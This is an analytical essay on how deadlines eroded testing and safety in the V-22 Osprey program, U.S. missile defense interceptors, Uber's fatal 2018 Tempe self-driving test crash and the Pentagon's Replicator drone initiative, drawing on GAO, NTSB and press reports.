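On the night of April 8, 2000, two V-22s approached the airport at Marana, Arizona, which was standing in for a remote landing site. The flight was part of the operational evaluation, which the program had to finish before full-rate production. The lead pilot started down late, with a tailwind, and descended faster than normal, then began tilting the rotors up without a signal. The second pilot began tilting 11 seconds later, climbed briefly and then sank at more than 3,900 feet per minute, presumably to get back into position. Flight data that the Department of Defense (2000) released that May show the second pilot banking right with a little right rudder in the last seconds. At about 300 feet and 40 knots, still sinking at more than 2,000 feet per minute, the second aircraft went out of control and hit the ground upside down. The crash killed four crew members and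 15 other Marines, FlightGlobal reported.

The V-22 was sinking at least two and a half times as fast as the manual advised. Marine Corps investigators named the high descent rate at low speed as the main cause of the crash and the lead crew's poor coordination as a contributing factor. The Navy's operational testers partly blamed the test program. GAO quotes them as writing that "because of incomplete developmental testing" of fast descents, the manual did not adequately warn pilots of the danger.

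The warning was also in the wrong place, under "settling with power," which in naval aviation means sinking because the engines cannot supply enough power. Naval pilots call vortex ring state "power settling." The Army uses the two terms the other way round, and the engineer who wrote the warning had trained as an Army pilot.

More testing would probably not have changed the limit. In flights after the crash, test pilots entered full vortex ring state seven times, always below 40 knots and while descending at 2,600 to 3,900 feet per minute, so a limit of 800 feet per minute left a wide margin. Earlier tests could have shown that, beyond the limit, the V-22 gives less warning than most helicopters and then rolls. The panel was not sure that the Marana pilots had understood the threat. All four were highly experienced in other aircraft, but each had fewer than 100 hours in the V-22.

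The missing tests therefore look like a contributing cause, but that is an inference. GAO did not claim that flying the other 70 conditions would have prevented the crash, and the panel thought the "unwritten root cause" might have been poor communication among engineers and between engineers and pilots.

### What the V-22 waivers covered

Before the V-22's operational evaluation, the program's managers asked for 21 waivers. One was for missing the targets for reliability and false alarms. Eleven were for serious defects, such as an inadequate cargo system. Nine were for required abilities the aircraft did not yet have, including flight in icing conditions, air combat maneuvers and aerial refueling. GAO reported that they obtained waivers of all three kinds.

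None of GAO's examples is about fast descents. One is about exterior lights too poor for formation flying with night-vision goggles. The second crew at Marana had trouble holding formation at night, but GAO does not connect the two.

The program also changed some of its requirements, according to official documents. The 1999 test plan reduced the critical questions about the aircraft's effectiveness from seven to four and left out amphibious operations. Separately, the allowed takeoff run on land increased from 500 feet to 3,000.

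Philip Coyle, who ran the Pentagon test office, reported to Congress in November 2000. According to Defense and the National Interest, he criticized several waivers but judged the V-22 "operationally effective", though not suitable for service. Suitability covers reliability and maintenance.

### A second crash and a slower schedule

The Navy had planned to decide on full-rate production in early December 2000. On December 11, a V-22 from the first operational squadron crashed in North Carolina, killing four Marines. A hydraulic line had failed, and when the pilot repeatedly reset the flight controls, a software fault helped make the aircraft uncontrollable. Nobody had noticed the fault in more than four years of laboratory tests and flights. Another V-22 had suffered a similar hydraulic failure in February 2000, but its pilot was so close to the runway that he landed without performing the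 reset that the manual called for, so the fault did not show up.

The Marine Corps asked to postpone the production decision. The review panel then recommended continuing with the V-22, which had met all 13 of its key performance requirements, and found no fundamental flaw in the tiltrotor concept. It also recommended cutting production to the lowest sustainable rate and spending the savings on finishing development. Slower production would leave fewer aircraft to modify once engineers had settled the design. The panel wanted test pilots to extend the fast-descent and formation flights and to complete other deferred tests as needed. It asked for a corrected manual, better simulator training and a cockpit warning. It also advised that only people essential to the mission should fly in the aircraft until it was ready for deployment.

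Flights resumed on May 29, 2002, with fast descents as the first priority. DOT&E, the Pentagon test office, described the new schedule as "event-based", meaning each block of testing began only when crews had completed the tests it depended on. In 2005 DOT&E reported that the limits for vortex ring state were well defined. The Marines had expected the V-22 to be ready for initial operations in the second quarter of 2001. They declared it ready in 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service. Even after the delay, GAO described persistent safety challenges in recent testimony and cited a 2023 crash off Japan that killed eight people.

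### An interceptor ordered for 2004

In the missile defense system, satellites detect an enemy launch, radars track the missile, and soldiers launch an interceptor from Alaska or California. A booster carries a "kill vehicle" into space and releases it. The kill vehicle uses its own sensors and thrusters to find the warhead, identify it and steer into it. It has to hit the warhead to destroy it, and the two close at about 10 kilometers per second, so an error of a hundredth of a second amounts to 100 meters. Under the Pentagon's current definitions, the kill vehicle would probably count as semi-autonomous, since people choose which missile to attack.

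The Missile Defense Agency was originally building a place to test this technology. Its management plan had eight steps which, if followed in order, would prove a design before production. The interceptor program was at the third step on December 16, 2002, when Bush signed the White House's *National Policy on Ballistic Missile Defense* (2002), which included a plan to begin deployment in 2004. The Arms Control Association noted that the announcement came less than a week after a failed test. The kill vehicle had not separated from its booster because vibration had broken a pin on a small circuit. Foam had steadied the circuit board in earlier tests, but the program had removed it to make the interceptor easier to produce and more reliable.

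By April 2003 the agency had canceled six intercept tests, four of which it had scheduled before fielding. In Government Executive's *Pentagon cancels three more missile defense tests* (2003), Coyle, by then out of office, called one of them the "dress rehearsal" for deployment. The agency's spokesman, Richard Lehner, said a radar test would better suit a period when staff were "simultaneously installing interceptors" and checking the system. His explanation is unusually direct evidence that a fielding date displaced a test. Lehner also said earlier tests had demonstrated the system's capability. Matt Martin, an arms control analyst, pointed out that the canceled test would have fallen in the presidential election season, but the timing alone does not show that the election influenced the decision.

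That left two intercept tests before fielding, and the agency ran neither in time. In April 2004 GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004) reported that delays to the interceptors had pushed intercept tests back by more than 10 months and that nobody had tested the system under unscripted, realistic conditions. GAO recommended independent operational testing of each version. The Pentagon replied that it did not need formal operational testing before full-rate production. But the agency could put interceptors into service without ever declaring full-rate production, so it might never have to do that testing.

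The agency met the president's date. By the end of September 2004 it had five interceptors in their silos, although it had not attempted an intercept since the failure of December 2002. In March 2005 GAO called the system's performance "uncertain and unverified."

### What concurrency cost

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) found that the interceptor program had been developing its technology while also designing, testing and producing the system. In two tests in fiscal year 2005, the interceptor failed to launch. In the second, the arms that held it in its silo did not retract fully, partly because of a corroded part. Agency officials told GAO that simple quality checks would have caught the corrosion.

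Program officials also told GAO that they had known for some time that their quality controls were weak, but had become inattentive to the problem while speeding up the schedule. The agency's own auditors found that the kill vehicle's contractor could not build a consistent product and that nobody could determine the design's reliability. This is one of the better-documented cases of erosion because the officials themselves linked the lapse to the schedule, whereas NASA managers had denied feeling any schedule pressure before *Columbia*.

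Concurrency, or fielding interceptors while still testing them, increased the number that needed repair. If engineers had found the weak parts when they had one test interceptor, they would have had only that one to fix. By the time they acted, nine were in silos in Alaska and California, and program officials recommended removing all nine to replace parts. The agency paid for a new test plan, which cost about $115 million, with money it had set aside to get two radars working.

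The agency had planned to field up to 20 interceptors by the end of 2005 but fielded 10. GAO blamed the shortfall on compromises made to speed up fielding, though an explosion at a supplier's plant also cut the supply of boosters. The estimated cost of the first version of the whole missile defense system, including ships and radars, rose from $6.7 billion to $7.7 billion. The agency attributed most of that increase to maintaining equipment already in the field.

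Pressure to field THAAD, a defense against shorter-range missiles, by an early date had nearly led to its cancellation in 1998, according to GAO. Eight of its first nine flight tests revealed problems. A program manager later switched to proving the technology first, and the tests went better.

The interceptor program repeated the overlap when it developed a newer kill vehicle. GAO reported in April 2012 that engineers had discovered a design problem after production began, and that the cost of the flight tests needed to confirm that the vehicle worked had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion.

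### Was a partly tested defense better than none?

Bush argued in his directive that the United States had no effective defense against long-range missiles, that states such as North Korea often took more risks than the Soviet Union had, and that deterrence and intelligence would sometimes fail. If so, an interceptor that might work is worth having while engineers improve it. Bush (2002), in *Statement Announcing a National Missile Defense Initiative*, called the first capabilities "modest", so he was not promising a complete defense. Since 1999, national policy set by Congress had been to deploy an effective defense as soon as it was technologically possible. Kill vehicles had also hit their targets in five of eight attempts by the end of 2002, which was some evidence that the idea worked.

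The argument is strong if the alternative is no interceptors at all. How much protection a few of them add depends on whether their failures are independent. Suppose each has a 50 percent chance of working and commanders fire four at one warhead. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. If the 50 percent is instead the chance that all four share a crippling defect, firing four is no better than firing one.

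Concurrency makes shared defects more likely because a factory builds a whole batch before tests have exposed the faults in it. The National Interest's *Missile Defense in Trouble?*, citing GAO's findings, reported that the Missile Defense Agency postponed a key test several times over 13 years before carrying it out in March 2019, when it fired two interceptors together.

The early record does not support Lehner's claim that tests had already demonstrated the capability. In 2006 the agency still could not estimate how well the system would perform, and every successful intercept had used surrogate or prototype parts. Officials still disagreed ten years later. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Missile Shield Still Has Much to Prove* reported that the Pentagon test office thought the interceptors could defend against a limited attack, while GAO found the flight tests "insufficient to demonstrate"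 a useful capability. The system did improve, and *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test* (Cutshaw, 2023) reports that soldiers successfully launched an upgraded interceptor in a flight test on December 11, 2023. That test supports the plan to improve the system in stages, but not the choice of 2004 as the starting date. Since no enemy fired a long-range missile at the United States, nobody knows whether the first interceptors would have worked or whether they deterred anyone.

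The case for fielding some interceptors does not justify canceling the tests either. The agency might have put fewer interceptors in silos and flown more of them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that the agency had dropped nine of 20 planned intercept tests, partly because it was short of missiles; engineers could not use interceptors in flight tests while they were kept ready for an attack.

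### Decisions on the record and the people harmed

The 21 waivers covered only known faults, because an official cannot waive a shortfall that nobody has found. The V-22's managers knew that the aircraft could not fly in icing conditions, so they could ask for permission to test it anyway. They did not know how it would behave in vortex ring state, and cutting the tests kept them from finding out. The program removed 54 of the flying-qualities conditions by rewriting its own test plan, and GAO mentions no decision to drop the last 16.

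The missile program made more of its choices openly. The Pentagon had effectively deferred its normal purchasing rules for the agency in early 2002, months before Bush set a date, and the agency's plan permitted early fielding from the third step onward. The agency announced some of the test cancellations, and others appeared in its published budget documents. Its quality control standards eroded without any such decision.

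Fifteen of the people killed at Marana were passengers. The missile program's failures cost taxpayers money and left the public relying on a defense it could not judge, partly because the agency's specific performance goals were secret.

Those differences may help explain what happened to the two schedules. Four days after the second V-22 crash, the defense secretary appointed the review panel, and a sequence of tests replaced the production date. The interceptors' failures led the agency to revise its test plan, but the interceptors stayed in service and new deadlines followed. In 2013, as GAO recounts, another defense secretary promised 14 more interceptors by the end of 2017. The agency then planned a replacement for 2028, and Defense News' *Next-gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky, watchdog says* (2024) reported that the agency would again overlap design and production while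 Congress pressed for an earlier date.

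## Uber's automated test car in Tempe, 2018

Uber was developing a self-driving car for its own ride service, so unlike the makers of the V-22 and the missile interceptors, it had no outside buyer. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of its test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car.

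Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), a unit of more than 1,000 people, had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own sensors and software. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's recorded data and video of its interior to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

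### The last six seconds

The car had radar, cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Its software put each object into one of four classes (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and then predicted where the object would go. The prediction depended on the object's class, since a vehicle in a lane will probably continue along it, and on the object's earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded those earlier positions. It assumed that anything classed as "other" would stay where it was.

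Radar picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and traveling at 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two paths above |
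| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, collision imminent |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk. ATG expected such people and trained its operators to watch for them. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB recorded Uber's reasons for its braking rules but no reason for this omission.

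At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path and there was no longer room to do so.

### Why the car did not brake

ATG's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, about 0.7 g, or braking that built up faster than a set rate. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second, a step called action suppression, while it checked whether the hazard was real. The operator could take over during that second, but the car gave no audible alert that she needed to. Uber explained that the software was prone to false alarms and that, without the delay, the car might make extreme maneuvers for no reason. This was a serious concern because a car that stops suddenly in traffic can cause a crash.

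After that second, the software would brake to its limit only if it could still avoid the collision. If it couldn't, it only sounded an alert and began to slow gently. According to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the NTSB's early findings, Uber ruled out emergency braking "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior." The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

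The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the impact speed if the car had braked immediately. When the software recognized the emergency, the car was traveling at 43 mph (19.3 meters per second), about 22 meters from the point of impact. Immediate braking at 7 meters per second squared would have cut the impact speed to √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22), or about 8 meters per second (18 mph). But ATG also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 meters per second cubed, and under that limit the car would still have been traveling at 30 mph or more. Removing only the one-second delay would therefore have reduced the impact speed much less than also relaxing the limit.

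The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians. ATG had these switch off whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brake unit had no way to choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB accepted that the problems were technical but concluded that ATG had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

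### One operator instead of two

These choices left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. Video from inside the car shows Vasquez looking down toward where she had put her phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, the final time from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. Streaming service records show a television program playing on her account for the whole trip. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet's data show that she was not using it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

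Until the autumn of 2017, ATG put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. In September and October it merged the two jobs. Uber told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made logging simple enough for one person. The NTSB agreed that the tablet made logging easier. However, the remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use it, and had no colleague to spot hazards or notice if the operator was using a phone.

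### What the NTSB found in the organization

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that ATG had contributed by assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators weakly, and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to an "inadequate safety culture." It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, reported that Robert Sumwalt, the agency's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions."

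Visual Expert, a website about human perception and accidents, called it astonishing that the NTSB documented how badly people perform this kind of monitoring and still named Vasquez as the sole probable cause. The objection has some merit, because ATG had designed a job that research predicted people would do badly. But streaming a program is more than a lapse of attention, and the company had forbidden it.

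ATG had engineers working on system safety but no operational safety division or safety manager. Its head of operations filled the manager's role without experience in safety management. ATG also had no formal safety plan, although Uber argued that its policies and engineering practices together amounted to one. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, company values guided safety instead. One was "We do the right thing. Period," which is even vaguer than the Pentagon's promise of "rigorous" testing.

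ATG had become lax about enforcing its more specific rules. It banned operators from using hand-held phones and pointed cameras at them, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. This was a firing offense under the company's disciplinary scale, but ATG fired only nine and retrained the other nine. Its policy also required drug tests before employment, at random and after a crash. Nobody who started after May 2017 took a pre-employment test, and nobody asked Vasquez to take a drug test after the crash, though her supervisor came to the scene. Investigators found no sign that she was impaired.

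Between September 2016 and March 2018, ATG's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. The test car hit something only twice, once a bent post in a bicycle lane and once a parked car after the operator had swerved away from oncoming traffic. Cars that brake for no reason may be more likely to be hit from behind, but the NTSB did not say whether Uber's had braked this way. This record contained little direct evidence that the software could fail to recognize a pedestrian. Still, *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) reported that top managers had been warned by email of frequent accidents. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reported that a manager in the self-driving unit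 had sent the email days before Herzberg's death.

### Launch targets and a ride for the chief executive

The first evidence about Uber's schedule came from a *New York Times* article published within a week of the crash. *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018) drew on 100 pages of company documents and two people familiar with the Arizona operation. ATG's target there was 13 miles of driving per operator intervention, and in March it was struggling to meet that target. Waymo, a competitor that expanded more slowly, had reported an average of nearly 5,600 miles per intervention in California, though on different roads.

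Autofile's *Uber had issues prior to crash* (2018) recounts that the same investigation found growing pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of 2018. Managers in Arizona also wanted to give Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's new chief executive, a "glitch-free ride" in April. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that some employees had objected on safety grounds to the switch to one operator. Khosrowshahi canceled the April visit, and Uber said the crash was not the reason.

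All of the above comes from one newspaper's reporting. Later in 2018, Business Insider separately interviewed seven current and former employees and read internal emails. The employees said leaders feared that Khosrowshahi would close the unit and wanted to show him progress. Jalopnik's *Uber Wanted To Put You In A Driverless Car*, citing *The New Yorker*, reported that he had considered closing it.

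Business Insider found that in November 2017 a member of the product team circulated a requirement that a large year-end demonstration include no more than one "bad experience" per ride. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's emergency maneuvers, such as slamming on the brakes or swerving hard. Within weeks they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking. The NTSB probably analyzed these same restrictions later, although it described a delay and a limit on braking rather than a complete ban.

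The engineers gave safety as their reason, writing that emergency maneuvers carried "real-world risk" if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. Business Insider's sources said managers had pressed for a smoother ride, and one employee pointed out that gentler responses would help. Others blamed confusion more than intent, because one team might not know that another had disabled a feature.

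The target for interventions carried a different risk. ATG could meet it by improving the software, but also if operators took control less often, and the emergency design depended on operators taking control. In its safety report of November 2018, Uber acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". Employees also described bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received these bonuses and that it had ended them. According to the NTSB, the operators' bonus, which Vasquez received for the last quarter of 2017, depended on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, not mileage.

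The 13-mile figure also casts doubt on one explanation for the change to a single operator. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that ATG had dropped the second person partly because "everything was going so well". The test route was 11.2 miles long, so a car that just met the target would have needed help nearly once a lap. That is a poor result for a self-driving car, but the operator would still have gone 20 minutes or more at a time without a problem, long enough for attention to wander.

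### How far the schedule explains the crash

There is good evidence that the targets existed, since separate groups of journalists found them and some saw internal documents. The evidence that the targets changed anyone's decisions is uneven.

The case for deadline pressure is strongest for the switch to one operator. Uber said the change let it run more cars, and more testing would have served a year-end launch. But Uber did not mention a date, and the change came before the November requirement for smooth rides. On hard braking, the two-day gap between the emails suggests a connection, and some employees saw one, but the engineers' written reason was plausible. Nobody has produced evidence that a date led ATG to switch off Volvo's braking. Within nine months of the crash, though, ATG had changed its radars' frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority. The company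 could have solved both problems before testing on public roads but chose not to wait.

The NTSB's final report does not mention a launch target or Khosrowshahi's ride, so the schedule explanation comes from the journalists and their sources. Schedule pressure and weak safety management are compatible explanations, because a company with weak safety management is less able to resist a deadline. But the schedule does not explain some of the failures well. Pre-employment drug tests had lapsed before Khosrowshahi arrived, and reviewing the operators' videos weekly would hardly have delayed a launch. In November 2017 ATG also stopped carrying passengers to concentrate on development, which removed one group of people from danger.

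Schedule pressure therefore probably contributed to the removal of the second operator and may have contributed to the braking rules, but nobody has established it as a cause of Herzberg's death. Officials in the interceptor program linked their own lapses to the faster schedule, but no Uber manager has done so on the record in any of these accounts.

### What Uber had told the public

Uber had made few public promises specific enough for an outsider to check. When it began offering rides in self-driving cars in Tempe in early 2017, two of its engineers sat in the front of each car. ATG, Uber's self-driving unit, dropped the second person that autumn. This changed an internal rule and required nobody's permission.

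Uber publicly and wrongly blamed the human driver after one of its cars ran a red light in San Francisco in December 2016. Internal documents and two employees indicated that the car's mapping software had failed to recognize six traffic lights, according to *A self-driving Uber ran a red light last December*. Anyone who relied on Uber's account would have thought that the software worked and the driver was the problem.

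The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had invited developers since September 2017 to publish assessments of their own safety. Uber published its first on November 2, 2018, more than seven months after the crash. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with an operator in the car. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the state's oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice and that state officials collected no safety information from the companies.

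### Changes at Uber and the call for mandatory assessments

ATG stopped all road testing the day after the crash and resumed on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had reversed nearly every choice that mattered in the Tempe crash. Two people rode in each car, and Volvo's automatic braking stayed on. The software no longer waited a second before braking, could brake to soften an impact it couldn't prevent, and could increase braking force four times as fast. It also kept an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed, and it accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but results at 25 mph are weak evidence of how the software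 would behave at 45 mph.

A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. ATG created a safety department separate from its development and testing teams, and any employee could now ask to halt testing. The pressure to show results continued. Business Insider found that ATG's senior leaders were told at a September 2018 meeting, "We need to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019." The company expected building a full safety management system to take until 2024. Uber sold ATG to Aurora, a self-driving company, in December 2020, according to Everything-PR's *Uber's Self-Driving Arc* (updated 2026).

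The NTSB also recommended that NHTSA require every developer testing on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and that NHTSA evaluate the submissions. By late 2019, only 16 developers had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 held permits to test in California. The documents varied widely in detail, and NHTSA did not publish any evaluation of them. The NTSB (2019) wrote to NHTSA's acting head on December 11, 2019, asking for a response within 90 days. The NTSB cannot make rules itself, and it had already observed that NHTSA did not seem to intend to set safety standards for these systems.

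In July 2018, Pennsylvania issued guidance on its own initiative that asked developers for either the federal self-assessment or a plan for reducing risks. State officials said the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. Applying was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state did so, and officials asked each for more information before granting a permit. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash but did not change its rules. When the NTSB finished its investigation 20 months later, another company could still legally have tested in Arizona the way Uber had.

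## Replicator and the Navy's drone boats

Uber's launch target became public only after the crash, when journalists heard from employees and obtained internal documents. The Pentagon announced the deadline for its Replicator initiative at a conference on August 28, 2023, where Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, said the armed forces would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems in domains such as the air and the sea within 18 to 24 months. Brookings (2025), a think tank that held a panel on Replicator near the end of that period, put the deadline at August 2025. The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them in combat, and their main purpose was to help deter China from starting a war in the Pacific.

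Replicator included small drone boats. Drone boats had an accident in Baltimore in August 2024, which the Coast Guard investigated, and two more in California in June and July 2025. Public information about the California accidents comes from a short Navy statement and journalists' anonymous sources, so there is less evidence about the deadline's influence than there was for the space shuttle or the missile interceptors.

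### A deadline before there were systems

In *Move Fast and Scale*, a history published in June 2026, Hicks and her former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, explain how the date came about. Both have an interest in Replicator's reputation, so their account is better evidence of what the planners intended than of how well the plan worked.

Hicks believed that the armed services had neglected unmanned systems for decades. In June 2023 Joy Shanaberger, her senior adviser on innovation, suggested that the department's leaders deliver one ambitious project quickly, as an example to everyone else. Setting a deadline would get something useful to commanders in the Pacific soon and might win over people who had grown cynical about reform. The budget calendar helped determine the deadline. Hicks saw the five-year spending plan that would begin in October 2024 as the Biden administration's last major chance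 to fund autonomy, and she expected Congress to want evidence of progress before then.

The planners asked whether industry could build enough systems that were ready, or at least "ready-enough." They looked for candidates in existing budgets and judged that the technology could mature within two years. Hicks then announced the goal before anyone had selected the systems, a sequence she and Sherman compare to the pledge to land on the moon. The date therefore cannot have come from a test plan for specific systems. At most, the planners could have roughly estimated how much testing drones in general would need.

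They also kept the goal from people who might have objected. Senior leaders across the department had agreed to a charter for a steering group that would tackle one military problem at a time in 18-month sprints. The charter did not mention the name Replicator or the choice of attritable drones as the first subject. Hicks's staff sent the final speech to the service secretaries' offices the evening before she gave it. Hicks and Sherman write that they wanted to stop anyone from trying to "water down, delay, or otherwise handicap" the initiative, and that after a public announcement there would be no going back.

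This secrecy was a reasonable way to deal with officials who were protecting their budgets. Robert Gates, an earlier defense secretary, had struggled to persuade Air Force leaders that drones belonged in their future. But secrecy also shuts out an official who thinks the systems need another six months of testing, and Hicks could not have known in advance which kind of objection she was avoiding. When the steering group first met, a month after the speech, some service leaders wanted more market research before choosing systems, but the date was already public.

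The announcement also made the date harder to change. The planners believed that telling China when the drones would arrive had deterrent value. If so, a public postponement would have shown China that the United States was behind.

### Was it concurrency?

The department normally identifies a military need, confirms it and then selects a system to meet it, which can take one to two years. Replicator's staff had about three months, from the steering group's first meeting to its December meeting. Hicks said in an August 2024 speech that they had run these steps in parallel. Officials confirmed the need together on a secure call instead of passing a memo from a combatant command to the Joint Staff and then to a service.

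She told her audience not to confuse this with concurrency, saying "this isn't building fighter jets before the design is done." The distinction is sound, because three offices that each need six weeks to review a request take 18 weeks in sequence but six weeks in parallel, and none has to skip its review. Working in parallel weakens a review only if it depends on another office's answer.

Hicks could cite other evidence of caution. She approved some of the systems the services nominated in December 2023 and sent others back for more development and analysis. Some of those joined a second group, which she approved in summer 2024. Replicator also drew on an earlier program of field experiments in which only nine of 23 projects were technically mature enough to hand over to the services.

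However, running approvals in parallel determines how fast the department chooses a system, while concurrency concerns how it then builds and tests that system. A program can do both, so Hicks's description of the approvals does not show whether Replicator's drones went into production too early.

Concurrency can also work. Hicks and Sherman quote GAO's 2009 finding that the Pentagon successfully produced, tested and fielded mine-resistant vehicles at the same time, using only proven technologies. They acknowledge that Replicator's drones, unlike those vehicles, had to integrate emerging technology.

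Their account of how they dealt with testers is more ambiguous. They list the testing community among the many offices that could each stop a program, though none could ensure its success. They accept that such checks may be vital, and describe a process in which everyone "gets what they need to get to 'yes'." Under that process, a tester might get more range time or might feel pressure to agree. The history gives no example of either.

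### The safety commitments Replicator inherited

The Defense Department's existing safety commitments applied to Replicator whether or not it made its own. The 2020 ethical principles covered its AI. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon had reissued seven months before Hicks's announcement, covered its armed drones but not unarmed boats.

Hicks and Sherman do not discuss the principles or the directive in the main text of their history. They describe in detail how officials found money, chose a name, handled the press and protected suppliers from hackers. In the conclusion, they ask whether Replicator encouraged "responsible development and adoption" of autonomy but do not describe any test or review that would help answer the question. These omissions do not show that officials ignored the rules. Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of the policy on autonomous weapons, was one of the planners'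 most influential advisers, but Hicks and Sherman credit him with helping to judge whether the goal was technically feasible, not with checking how the directive would apply.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to find out more. The planners published their intentions and timetable but released details of the systems only when they judged it safe. The Defense Department's inspector general completed an evaluation of the first group of systems in September 2025, but *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) is classified and has no redacted version. Its full title refers to whether the systems could meet the Pacific command's operational needs, a wider question than safety.

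Members of Congress received dozens of briefings and some of the classified details. Everyone else has mostly had to rely on interviews, as is common with military AI. *Project Maven* (Manson, 2026), a history of an earlier Pentagon AI program that Hicks's department built on, is based on more than 200 interviews with insiders and opponents.

The August 2025 deadline was public, but only people with clearances could see which tests the systems had passed. A missed deadline would therefore bring public criticism sooner than a shortened test would.

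### Hundreds delivered, not thousands

The first systems reached troops in the late spring of 2024. Replicator cost about $1 billion over two years. Congress passed the 2024 budget six months late and never passed a regular defense budget for 2025, so officials moved money from other accounts and kept the deadline. Hicks and Sherman say Replicator was still on track when Hicks left office in January 2025.

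Replicator appears to have missed its target. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that several current and former officials said deliveries were in the hundreds. The Washington Times (2025) reached the same conclusion that November but noted that the exact number was classified. A former military official at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that coordinated Replicator, said that thousands more were on contract when he left in June. Hicks and Sherman write that they cannot say whether industry delivered enough by the end of August, or why it might not have.

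According to DroneXL (2025), which summarized reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, several of the chosen drones had failed repeatedly in tests. The newspaper's sources also said that some systems were too expensive or too slow to build in large numbers, and that software could not yet control many drones from different makers at once.

People involved disagreed about who was responsible. Some told the *Journal* that the services had pushed to buy systems that were not ready. Senator Rick Scott blamed Replicator, saying at an April 2026 hearing that it had "forced the Navy into a one-time buy" of small drone boats (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, 2026). Hicks and Sherman write that the services nominated the systems themselves. These accounts could all be partly true, since a service told to nominate something within three months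 may put forward whatever it has.

William Hartung, a researcher at the Quincy Institute and a critic of Pentagon spending, called the delays "totally predictable" in Responsible Statecraft. For safety, though, a missed target may be a good sign. If the services held back drones because they failed tests, then the tests worked and took priority over the deadline. The published numbers fit that explanation, but they also fit slow production, with units receiving whatever the factories could finish.

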